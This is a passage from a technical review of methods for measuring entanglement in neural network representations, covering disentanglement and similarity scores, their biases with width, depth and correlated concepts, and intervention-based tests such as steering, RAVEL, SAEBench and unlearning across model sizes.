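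The choice of probe also affected which factors appeared most entangled, and could change the ranking of models. For one model, object colour and size appeared most entangled when measured with importances from decision trees, while viewing angle and wall colour did when measured with mutual information. The researchers recommend the DCI formula with either kind of importance, and ideally both. The scores were stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less stable with 100.

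These findings come from small image models, but the problem also occurs elsewhere. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA at major venues from 2020 to 2025. MCC was the most common score, used in 25 papers, while nine used R² (the variance in the concepts that a regression explains) and two used DCI. Earlier reviews had warned that which method appears best depends on the score used. Joshi and colleagues instead built representations by hand, so they knew the right answer and any error had to come from the score.

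### Correlated concepts

Suppose sentiment and formality have a correlation of 0.6, so 80% of reviews are either positive and formal or negative and informal. The table compares a faithful representation, (z₁, z₂), with a half-mixed one, (z₁ + 0.5z₂, 0.5z₁ + z₂). Each representation is the same in the columns for correlations of 0 and 0.6.

| Score | Faithful, correlation 0 | Faithful, correlation 0.6 | Half-mixed, correlation 0 | Half-mixed, correlation 0.6 |
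|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement, mutual information | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement, decision trees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Linear CKA between the two units | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

The faithful representation loses more than a quarter of its MIG and three quarters of its DCI score because a review's sentiment now carries 0.28 bits of information about its formality. The sentiment unit carries the same 0.28 bits, as any accurate record of sentiment must. CKA rises from 0 to 0.36 for the same reason.

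MCC has the opposite fault. It leaves the faithful representation at 1 but raises the half-mixed one, because a unit that contains some formality correlates better with sentiment when the two concepts go together. In general, if each unit contains its own concept plus ε times the other, with ε between 0 and 1, the correlation between concept and unit is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ),

where ρ is the correlation between the concepts. Joshi and colleagues derive this formula and show that it approaches 1 as ρ approaches either 1 or −1. In their simulations, MCC reached 0.97 for entangled representations. MIG for perfectly separated factors fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

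Decision trees give a score of 1 in every column because the sign of each half-mixed unit is enough to identify its concept. The trees therefore don't use the second unit, and the score doesn't reflect the extra information in the first. This is the concept leakage described earlier, which arises here partly because the concepts have only two values.

For correlated factors, Joshi and colleagues recommend R², which does not depend on the correlation when the representation contains all the factors. But R² is 1 for both representations in the table, so it cannot distinguish them.

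*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* proposes two scores that do not require independent factors. A unit is sufficient for a concept if it contains all the information about the concept that the input does, and minimal if it contains nothing about the input beyond the concept. Averaging these over units and concepts gives

sufficiency = I(r; z)/I(z; x) and minimality = I(r; z)/I(r; x)

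for each matched pair, where x is the input. The faithful representation scores 1 on both at either correlation. The half-mixed one has a minimality of 0.5 without correlation and 0.58 with it, so the score still drifts a little, but it no longer counts the correlation between concepts against an accurate representation. The difficulty is in estimating I(r; x). For a deterministic network with continuous activations this quantity is infinite, and any finite value depends on how one bins the activations or adds noise to them.

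Another solution is to change the test data. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) trains image models on correlated factors but scores them on test sets without the correlation, following Funke and colleagues. Methods that simply forced the parts of the representation to be independent had low mutual information between those parts but predicted the factors poorly. They would have looked best if the paper had reported only mutual information. Researchers could build a similar test for text by choosing equal numbers of all four kinds of review, though rare combinations may be unusual in other ways.

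Scores on correlated data are hard to interpret, even when they look reassuring. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) introduced correlations between one, two or three pairs of factors in a data set of three-dimensional shapes. Its method's DCI score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80 in each case. The drop could be due to chance, since each setting had three training runs and standard deviations were as high as 0.1. If the drop is real, the correlations could have affected the score, the representation or both.

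### More units than concepts

Language models have thousands of units and sparse autoencoders often have tens of thousands, while a researcher might have labels for a few dozen concepts. Scores that assume one unit per concept can then overstate or understate disentanglement. Joshi and colleagues constructed a representation in which several units together encoded each factor and no unit encoded more than one. When the number of units per factor rose from two to ten, MCC fell from about 0.85 to about 0.65, although every factor remained fully recoverable, while DCI disentanglement correctly stayed close to 1.

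DCI failed when every unit was a linear mixture of all the factors. Its disentanglement score should have stayed low, but it rose from about 0.42 when there were 1.5 times as many units as factors to about 0.80 when there were ten times as many. This matters for claims about scale because adding mixed units made the representation look more disentangled.

Missing concepts can also go unnoticed. Joshi and colleagues prove that if a representation encodes some independent factors perfectly and drops the rest, DCI disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 as the sample grows. A dropped factor has no important units, so it has no weight in the average, and only informativeness falls. A small model that represented 10 of 100 concepts could therefore match the disentanglement and completeness scores of a larger model that represented all 100.

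With many units, some will correlate with a concept by chance. If the activations are noise, each sample correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. The best of m units then has a correlation of roughly √(2 ln m / n). With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.12 for 1,000 units and 0.13 for 4,000. With 100 inputs and 4,000 units, it is 0.41, so the number of inputs matters much more than the number of units.

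Joshi and colleagues advise against MCC when the number of units is more than a tenth of the number of inputs. But the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of units, so a fixed ratio of units to inputs is a crude guide for very wide models. In their simulations, noise scored even higher than the formula predicts, at about 0.83 in one case where the formula gives 0.48. Calculating the score for random activations with the same numbers of units, concepts and inputs is safer. R² stayed close to 0 in this test because it measures predictions on inputs the probe has not seen.

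Joshi and colleagues found no single reliable score for large dictionaries. They recommend using several scores, along with a random baseline and a control representation with as many units as factors. Their tests did not include discrete factors or representations learned by real networks, so the sizes of these errors may differ in language models.

### Why similarity rises with width and depth

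Similarity scores between networks are an even clearer example of how size can create a trend. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of the evidence for this reflects how the scores behave in wide and deep networks.

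Suppose two networks process the same n inputs and produce activations of widths d_x and d_y that have nothing to do with each other. For simplicity, let every unit have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the others in its network. The true covariance between any unit in one network and any unit in the other is 0, but its estimate from n inputs has variance 1/(n − 1). There are d_x·d_y such pairs, so the expected sum of their squares is

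E‖C‖² = d_x·d_y / (n − 1).

Each error is small, but squaring prevents them from cancelling, and the number of errors grows with both widths. CKA divides this sum by terms that also grow with width, though not fast enough to remove the effect. When both networks have width d, its value for unrelated activations is approximately d/(n − 1 + d). The same noise inflates the score when the networks do share something. The table gives approximate values for 1,024 inputs:

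| Width of both networks | CKA if unrelated | CKA if the true value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave like those of a narrower network, and the inflation is milder but still measurable. Gröger and colleagues compared image models from the same families on 1,024 images and found that the score expected by chance rose with total width, with a correlation of 0.88.

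Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to compare networks of different widths. For unrelated activations, its average correlation peaks when the width is close to the number of inputs and then declines. Neighbourhood scores are much less sensitive to width. Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) finds the k inputs closest to each input in both networks and reports the fraction that the two lists share. Its expected value for unrelated networks is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, regardless of width.

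Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often do not know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. With more pairs, the best accidental match is likely to be higher. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum exceeds the average chance score by at most a constant times √(log M), where M is the number of pairs. In their simulations with unrelated layers, the best CKA score rose steadily as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the two effects add up.

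### The permutation correction

To find out what score chance would produce, one can break the link between the networks by shuffling the inputs of one of them, so that the first network's activations for one input are paired with the second's for another. The widths and the distribution of activations in each network stay the same. The correction then works as follows:

1. Calculate the ordinary score s.
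2. Shuffle and recalculate, at least 200 times.
3. Sort the shuffled scores together with the original, and take the value τ that only about 5% exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

A perfect score remains 1, and a score no better than chance usually becomes 0. With thousands of units, τ is close to the average chance score, so applying step 4 to the table above gives approximately the true value of 0.25 at all three widths.

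If the reported figure is the best score over all pairs of layers, each shuffled figure must also be a maximum. Each shuffle applies the same reordering to every layer, recalculates the scores for all layer pairs and takes the highest. Correcting each pair separately and then choosing the best does not remove the effect of depth. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so the shuffling has to preserve any grouping among them, such as several sentences from the same document.

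### What remains of the convergence

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of models, from three families of language models and five families of vision models. They then calculated how strongly similarity to the vision models increased with the language models' capability, before and after the correction:

| Score | Correlation with capability, before | After |
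|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased HSIC estimate | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Most of the trend disappears for the scores that compare overall geometry, though linear CKA keeps a correlation of 0.45, which is weaker but not negligible. The unbiased estimate already corrects for width, so the remaining trend it loses here probably came from the search over layers. All 204 pairs were still more similar than expected by chance, but the correction removes most of the evidence that overall similarity grows with capability.

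The neighbourhood scores keep their trend, with more capable language models matching vision models better on which inputs are close to each other. However, a version of CKA that responds only to very short distances found no significant similarity for most pairs, so the models do not match on how close those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The correlations in the table measure how consistently similarity rises with capability, not how much it rises, so they do not show that the representations are nearly identical.

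Convergence between models is not evidence that either one is disentangled, and neither is agreement between training runs. The CKA between (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) and (z₁, z₂) is 1, yet MIG is 0 for the first representation and 1 for the second. Comparing neighbourhoods has the same limitation, because rotating a representation does not change which inputs are close together.

### Requirements for comparing model sizes

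Anyone claiming that larger models are less entangled should first state which sense of entanglement they mean, because the scores can move in opposite directions. In the examples above, extra units erroneously lowered the apparent entanglement under DCI, which would make larger models look more disentangled, while greater width erroneously raises the apparent dependence under CKA, which would make them look less so.

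The score should also not change under transformations that have no meaning in the layer it measures. MIG and DCI suit a layer of neurons, but in the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary, both would partly measure the choice of axes. CKA is unaffected by rotations but not by the uneven stretching that linear equivalence allows. R² from an unpenalised linear regression is unaffected by both, so it cannot detect mixed coordinates or overlapping directions. Measuring overlap in a layer with arbitrary axes requires a justified inner product, such as the causal one in the final layer, chosen by the same rule at every model size.

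Every width needs its own null baseline. For scores that use labels, one can shuffle the labels among the inputs and repeat the entire analysis, including any search for the best unit, layer or probe setting. This shows what the score would be if the activations were unrelated to the concepts. As with linear probes, an untrained network of the same width should be a second baseline.

The concepts, texts and probe must be the same for every model size. If each model were scored only on the concepts it represents well, a larger model would be scored on a longer and probably harder list. A fixed list avoids this, and reporting informativeness alongside disentanglement shows which concepts a small model lacks. The texts should contain the combinations of concepts in equal numbers where possible, or the score should measure dependence among texts that share a concept's value. Each size also needs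 several training runs, because the random seed affects the scores.

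## Measuring entanglement by intervening on the model

Scores based on activations and labels leave out the later layers, so they cannot show whether changing part of a representation would change only one concept. Researchers can test this directly by altering that part while the model processes a text, leaving the rest unchanged, and comparing the outputs with and without the alteration.

### Effect matrices

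An effect matrix records these comparisons for several concepts. Each row is a concept that the researchers steer, each column is a concept that they measure in the output, and each entry is the resulting change in log-odds. For three concepts it might look like this:

| Concept steered | Change in sentiment | Change in formality | Change in past tense | Share on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 60% |
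| Formality | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Past tense | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |

The share on target is the intended effect divided by the sum of all effects in the row, ignoring signs. For sentiment it is 3.0/(3.0 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 60%. The same calculation down a column shows whether a concept responds only to its own steering. Steering sentiment accounts for 94% of the total change in sentiment, but steering formality accounts for only 50% of the total change in formality, because steering sentiment changes formality almost as much. So steering other concepts has little effect on sentiment, although steering sentiment affects other concepts.

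The share depends on the number of concepts in the matrix. An intervention that moved every concept equally would have a share of 33% with three concepts and 10% with ten. Comparing two models therefore requires the same list of concepts for both and a null baseline from steering along random directions.

### Four concepts in two language models

Mueller and colleagues measured effect matrices with sentences from an artificial grammar, 382,459 for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence had a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). These concepts were independent by default. To make two values correlate, such as science and positive sentiment, they oversampled training sentences that combined them, raising the correlation to as high as 1. The concepts stayed independent in the test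 sentences, so correlations there could not distort the scores.

The researchers used two pretrained language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without training them further. They analysed the models' activations with linear probes and four kinds of sparse autoencoder. Two were the standard ReLU and TopK types. The third, SpADE, can capture concepts that no linear boundary separates. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from differences between the activations of two sentences. For comparison, the researchers also used publicly available autoencoders trained on ordinary text, a random autoencoder and the raw activations.

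The scores based on correlation were mostly favourable. Probes identified the concepts better than any autoencoder until the correlation in the training sentences reached about 0.9. The shift autoencoders' mean correlation coefficient stayed steady even at a correlation of 1, as the theory behind them predicts. All the autoencoders scored high on DCI disentanglement, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from their features. However, completeness was low, and a probe's accuracy generally levelled off only once it could use about ten features.

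For the steering test, the researchers took the feature most correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in training. They added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that only the steered feature changed. A probe on the final layer then measured the effect on every concept value. From these effects they calculated two ratios, selectivity and independence. Selectivity is the feature's effect on its target value divided by its total effect on the values of other concepts. Independence is the same effect on the target divided by the total effect that other concepts' features have on that target.

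| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

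A selectivity of r means that a share r/(1 + r) of the change falls on the target, so these averages correspond to shares of 20% to 46%. Some individual features did better, and the best reached a selectivity of 1.29, or 56%. A feature that moved all the values equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14, because each value is compared with seven to nine values of other concepts. Even the ReLU features were roughly twice as selective as that. The ratios somewhat understate how selective steering is, because they count a shift in tense twice, once for past and once for present.

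Gemma is about 30 times larger than Pythia, but the table shows no consistent effect of size. TopK features were less selective in Gemma when the training correlation was 0.1 and more selective when it was 0.9. The models also differ in architecture and training data, and the TopK autoencoders explained about 94% of the variance in Pythia's activations but only 78% in Gemma's.

Finally, the researchers steered two features at once. The combined change in log-odds was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each one alone, with an R² of at least 0.98 for every autoencoder tested. The features therefore barely interacted, although many affected several concepts.

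### Why these findings are consistent

A sparse autoencoder detects a feature with one vector and adds it back to the representation with another. Correlation scores depend on when the feature is active, while the effects of steering depend on the direction added and how later layers respond to it.

Suppose later layers read sentiment from the first coordinate and formality from the second. An autoencoder has two features, A and B, both active only on positive reviews. A adds the vector (1, 0.5) and B adds (1, −0.5), so without steering they add up to (2, 0) on these reviews, which changes only sentiment. Each feature's activation depends only on sentiment, so disentanglement is perfect, but completeness is low because the concept is spread over two features. Steering A alone raises sentiment by 1 and formality by 0.5. Steering B alone raises sentiment by 1 and lowers formality by 0.5. Steering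 both raises sentiment by 2 and leaves formality unchanged, which is the sum of the separate effects.

The example reproduces all the findings, although training an autoencoder for sparsity would favor merging two features that are always active together. If something similar happens in real models, steering all of a concept's features together should be more selective than steering one. Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity only for single features, so they did not test this. They repeated their measurements with features chosen for their effect on the output instead of their correlation with the concept. The effects were larger but slightly less selective, so choosing features by correlation does not explain the side effects.

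The lack of interaction is weak evidence of separation, because effects add up whenever the later layers respond roughly linearly to the changes, even if each feature affects many concepts. Additive effects are almost guaranteed for the shift autoencoders, because they work on the final layer, which is also where the linear probe is applied.

### Replacing one attribute of an entity

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that uses questions about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of these categories has at least four attributes. A city, for example, has a country, a language, a continent, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude. The test keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without any intervention.

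Suppose a researcher thinks that certain features represent a city's continent. The model processes "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher replaces the values of these features with the values they take in a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The researcher then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French. The prompt, the model and all other features stay the same. The method gets two scores, which the final score averages:

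- Cause is the proportion of cases in which the target attribute changes to that of the other entity.
- Isolation is the proportion of cases in which another attribute stays the same, averaged over all the other attributes.

In tests on Llama-2-7B, the results on entities that the methods had not seen in training were as follows:

| Method | Average of cause and isolation |
|---|---|
| Replacing the whole vector | 40.5% |
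| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8% |
| Subspace trained to change the target | 56.5% |
| Subspace trained to change the target and preserve the rest | 60.1% |

A method that changed nothing would score about 50%, with perfect isolation and almost no causal effect. The autoencoder scored no better, which shows why both parts of the score matter. Replacing more dimensions generally increased the causal effect and reduced isolation, so methods can be compared only if their whole trade-off is shown or they are equal on one of the two parts.

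Layer depth also mattered. With the best method, isolation for the country attribute rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Comparing models of different sizes at the same layer number could therefore confuse the effect of size with that of relative depth.

### The disentanglement tests in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test as one of its evaluations for sparse autoencoders. It uses three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates, and a learned mask selects the features that best satisfy both goals. On Gemma-2-2B, a supervised method that can rotate the representation scored 0.87.

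Recent autoencoders still score well below 0.87. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average of 0.717 over five training seeds, with 0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training penalty that reduces two known faults of autoencoders, splitting one concept over many features and failing to activate a general feature when a more specific one is active. The penalty left the RAVEL score about the same. Because the scores of 0.72 and 0.87 come from the same model, the gap is due to the methods, and a low autoencoder score does not show that the model itself entangles the attributes. A study of model size would need to use the best available method at every size, and it would still measure only the separation that the method could find.

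SAEBench also has two tests that set features to zero. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on data in which, for example, every professor is male and every nurse is female. It zeroes the features most associated with gender and measures how much better the classifier then predicts profession on balanced data. The score is this improvement divided by the improvement needed to match a classifier trained on profession alone. If accuracy rises from 60% to 81%, and the classifier trained on profession alone reaches 95%, the score is 21/35 = 0.6. Targeted probe perturbation trains one probe for each of several classes, then zeroes the features for one class. The score is the accuracy lost by that class's probe minus the average accuracy lost by the other probes.

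Both tests hold the activations and probes fixed and do not run the rest of the language model. This makes them faster, but they cannot detect side effects that arise in later layers. In the original results, most autoencoders did worse on spurious correlation removal as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The exception was the Matryoshka type, which learns nested dictionaries of several sizes. Zeroing more features did not remove the general pattern, so altering a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary does not fully explain it.

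Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious faults in both tests. On synthetic data with known features, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. When targeted probe perturbation zeroed ten features, its score had a correlation of −0.03 with the quality of the learned directions. When the tests zeroed 500 features, both scores fell as training continued, which would rank untrained autoencoders above trained ones. Chanin recommends using neither test. These faults also weaken the finding about dictionary size, which relied partly on the two tests.

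The RAVEL score was more consistent. Five repeated runs on one autoencoder gave a mean of 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, though its cause component varied much more. Researchers can't check the RAVEL score against known features in the same way, because it requires a real language model.

These scores are also hard to compare across models. Karvonen and colleagues found higher targeted probe perturbation scores in a randomly initialised Pythia-1B than in the trained model. They warn that this score and the spurious correlation removal score measure changes in probe accuracy within a single model, and the probes start from different accuracies in different models.

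### Does entanglement make unlearning more harmful?

Interpretability researchers have long suspected that entanglement makes it harder to remove some knowledge from a model without damaging the rest. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by training six language models of 254 million parameters on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The models differed in how separately they represented biology, which made up about 3.7% of the tokens.

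To separate biology from other subjects, the researchers reserved a small part of each layer for it: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. In a special phase of training, biology articles updated only this part. The researchers switched it off for a random 10% of other articles, so that the model learned to work without it. The remaining articles updated the whole model. The length of the special phase varied, taking up the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

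Three scores then compared the final-layer vectors of texts about biology with those of other texts. One compared the spread within each group with the distance between the groups, and the other two measured the distance between the two distributions. All three showed greater separation as the special phase got longer, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. These scores measure the overlap between whole subject areas, which is related to geometric overlap, but they do not compare concept directions.

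The researchers applied three unlearning methods to each model:

- Weighted gradient ascent increases the model's error on biology while training it on texts to retain.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains on the texts to retain while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- Representation misdirection pushes middle-layer activations for biology towards random directions while holding those for other texts in place.

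They compared the damage when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The table gives the damage in the most separated models relative to the model with ordinary training. Adjacent knowledge means medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the unlearning methods did not use in training.

| Unlearning method | Damage to retained knowledge | Damage to adjacent knowledge |
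|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 25% | about 25% |
| Weight divergence regularisation | about 77%, errors overlap | slightly lower, errors overlap |
| Representation misdirection | about 25% | no clear order |

Weighted gradient ascent split the six models into the same two groups as the separation scores did. It damaged models with a special phase of 40% or less more than those with 60% or more, and it damaged the model with ordinary training most at every level of forgetting. Representation misdirection produced a less regular pattern, in which the 20% model did about as well as the most separated ones, but it caused very little damage to any of the models.

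This is the best direct evidence so far that entanglement causes practical problems, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Their training procedure also concentrates biology in particular parameters, which could itself make biology easier to remove. With only one model at each level of entanglement, some of the differences might come from chance variation in training. The models all had the same number of parameters, so the experiment does not test whether larger models are less entangled.

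Facts that share structure with others are sometimes easier to remove. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) examined facts that were targets of unlearning. Before unlearning, models recalled facts with many strong links to other facts more easily. After gradient ascent, those facts were less likely to survive in all eight combinations of subject and model, though the correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.25. The proposed explanation is that unlearning one fact also damages others that share its parameters, which is useful only when those other facts are also meant to be removed and harmful when they should be kept.

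### Objections to intervention tests

Steering can push activations outside their usual range, as when it sets a feature to five times its maximum, so the side effects may have little to do with how the model normally works. RAVEL largely avoids this problem by using values that the features take on real inputs, although a vector that combines Tokyo's continent with the rest of Paris may never occur naturally. Steering at several strengths would help, since side effects that appear only at extreme strengths are less relevant.

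The kind of intervention also matters, because a test that only zeroes activations would miss the units in Bal's toy network that never activated for a feature but could still steer it.

Strength is harder to match across concepts and models. Adding a vector of the same length can have a large effect in one model and a small one in another, because their activations differ in size. The scale of measurement also matters. In the first row of the effect matrix above, doubling all three changes in log-odds leaves the share on target at 60%. If we measure changes in probability instead, with each concept starting at 50%, doubling the strength lowers the share from 51% to 42%. This happens because the target's probability is already close to 100% and can hardly rise further, while the side effects keep growing.

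A better approach is to choose the strength separately for each concept and model so that the target changes by the same amount, and then compare the side effects. The unlearning experiment did this by comparing damage at equal increases in biology loss. If no reasonable strength produces the chosen change in a small model, researchers should report a failure to control the concept, because a share calculated from a tiny effect is mostly noise.

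The classifier that measures the output may also confuse concepts. On ordinary sentences, the probes of Mueller and colleagues did no better than chance on concepts other than their own, but they could still misread activations that steering has made unusual. RAVEL avoids probes by using the model's own answers, but this measurement is coarser. If an intervention on the continent lowered the probability of "French" from 95% to 55%, the answer would still be "French", so the test would record perfect isolation.

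Finally, some side effects are correct. If an intervention makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model should also place it in Asia, yet RAVEL counts the change of continent as a failure of isolation. The same problem can arise with sentiment and domain, which were independent in the grammar's sentences. Pythia and Gemma were trained on ordinary text, where scientific writing may well be more neutral than fantasy. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating in advance which entries of the effect matrix should be nonzero and counting only departures from that pattern as entanglement.

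Such links do not explain every failure. Huang and colleagues found that none of five supervised methods could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. A link could explain the first failure, since a change of country gives some reason to expect a change of language. It does not explain the second, because a city's latitude does not determine its longitude.

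## Ordinary models of different sizes: what has been measured

Researchers have compared single neurons, the arrangement of whole layers and the effects of interventions in models of different sizes that learned from ordinary data, without concept labels. Something improves with size in almost every comparison. But the improvements concern different senses of entanglement, and some would also appear if larger models had simply learned more concepts.

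### Neurons that recur across models

The study with the largest models, by Dravid and colleagues, looked for neurons shared between models. They ran about 10 million tokens of text through two independently trained models of similar size and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each correlated most strongly with the other. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had about 40,000 to 2 million neurons.

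The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matches, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks produced few matches, and shuffling one model's inputs left only about 20 to 100 matches. Neither baseline showed a steady trend with size, so having more candidate neurons does not explain the growth.

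The researchers measured a neuron's selectivity by taking the cosine between the vector it adds to the residual stream and each token's unembedding, then calculating the excess kurtosis of these cosines. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and high when a few values are extreme. For example, if 50 tokens out of 50,000 have cosines ten standard deviations above the rest, it is about 7.7. The average for recurring neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, while the average for other neurons stayed close to zero.

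This measure is better than an average cosine for comparing models of different widths, because its value for random directions is close to zero at any width. It also depends less on the choice of axes, because the inner product of a neuron's output with a token's unembedding is the neuron's direct effect on that token's logit. This effect is the same in equivalent models, and only the division by the unembedding's length can differ. But a neuron that favours a few tokens need not represent one concept, and the measure ignores any effect that passes through later layers. A second measure, the kurtosis of the neuron's input, gave a similar pattern in Pythia.

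A more serious difficulty is that the recurring neurons make up a smaller share of a larger model. Suppose selectivity followed the same exponential distribution, with an average of 1, in models of every size, and the recurring neurons were always the most selective. If 10% of neurons recurred in a small model and 2% in a large one, their average selectivity would rise from 3.3 to 4.9 even though the distribution had not changed. Comparing the same top fraction of neurons, ranked by selectivity, at every size would show how much of the trend this effect explains.

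One recurring neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model picked out JavaScript almost perfectly from a collection of code in six languages, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. A non-recurring neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above chance. In the 160-million-parameter model, switching off the recurring neurons, about 7% of the total, damaged predictions much more than switching off the same number of other neurons. As model size increased, the texts that activated recurring neurons most strongly also shifted from general prose towards code and mathematics. Larger models therefore seem to dedicate neurons to rarer subjects, which is different from making existing neurons more selective.

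The amount of training data does not explain these trends within the Pythia family, because all its models were trained on the same mixture for the same number of tokens. In a separate test on five Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, the exponent settled at 0.68 to 0.69 after about 50 billion tokens, and further training hardly changed the number of matches. But depth and width grow together in these comparisons, so either could be the cause.

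Image models followed similar power laws, except for DINOv3, in which the number of matches showed no steady trend with size. DINOv3's training adds constraints on the intermediate representations, so the pattern depends on the training objective as well as on the number of neurons.

### A model of limited neuron capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which features compete for neurons. There are N neurons and a longer list of features, and feature r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. The isolation sᵣ of a feature is a ratio of variances in the neuron that carries it most cleanly: the part due to the feature, divided by the part due to everything else. The network chooses the isolations to maximise

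Σᵣ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm expresses diminishing returns, since making a noisy feature cleaner helps more than purifying one that is already clean. The budget is proportional to N because the total variance of the activations is.

At the optimum, moving a little isolation from one feature to another brings no gain, so r^(−β)/(1 + sᵣ) must be equal for all features with positive isolation. If isolation falls to zero at rank r₀, this gives

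sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r up to r₀, and 0 for less important features.

Substituting this into the budget shows that r₀ grows as N^(1/β). When β = 2 and κ = 1, r₀ is 1 + √N, and the model gives the following results:

| | 10,000 neurons | 40,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the 10th most important feature | 101 | 403 |
| Features with an isolation of at least 3 | 50 | 100 |
| These features as a share of neurons | 0.5% | 0.25% |
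| Total isolation divided by number of neurons | 1 | 1 |

A feature with an isolation above 1 has a neuron of its own, because it accounts for more than half of that neuron's variance and no other feature can do the same. The model is based on the assumption that such neurons recur across networks, while each network mixes the less important features differently. Under this assumption, quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the number that recur, halves the fraction that recur, and makes the most important features purer.

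The bottom row follows from the budget. Total isolation grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, so the larger network in this model does not separate features better on average. It concentrates isolation on the most important features and represents more features in mixed form.

The observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. Without an independent measurement of how importance falls with rank, the exponent is a fit to the data, not a prediction. Simulations that used the isolations given by the theory recovered the expected exponents. This confirms that the matching procedure can detect the pattern, but not that real networks divide their capacity this way.

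### Words and their contexts

Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, measured overlap between regions of the representation in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Conklin labelled each vector from 256,000 Wikipedia sentences with its token, its bigram (a sequence of two tokens) and its trigram (a sequence of three). The disentanglement score is the entropy of the labels' average distribution over regions minus the average entropy of each label's own distribution. For two equally common labels, the score is 1 bit if they never share a region and 0 if both spread evenly over the same two regions.

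To compare models of different widths, Conklin split every vector into 32-dimensional pieces and averaged the scores. Bigrams and trigrams were more separate in larger models, and context took up a larger share of the representations. Individual tokens took up a smaller share according to the text, but a larger share according to the caption of the matching figure.

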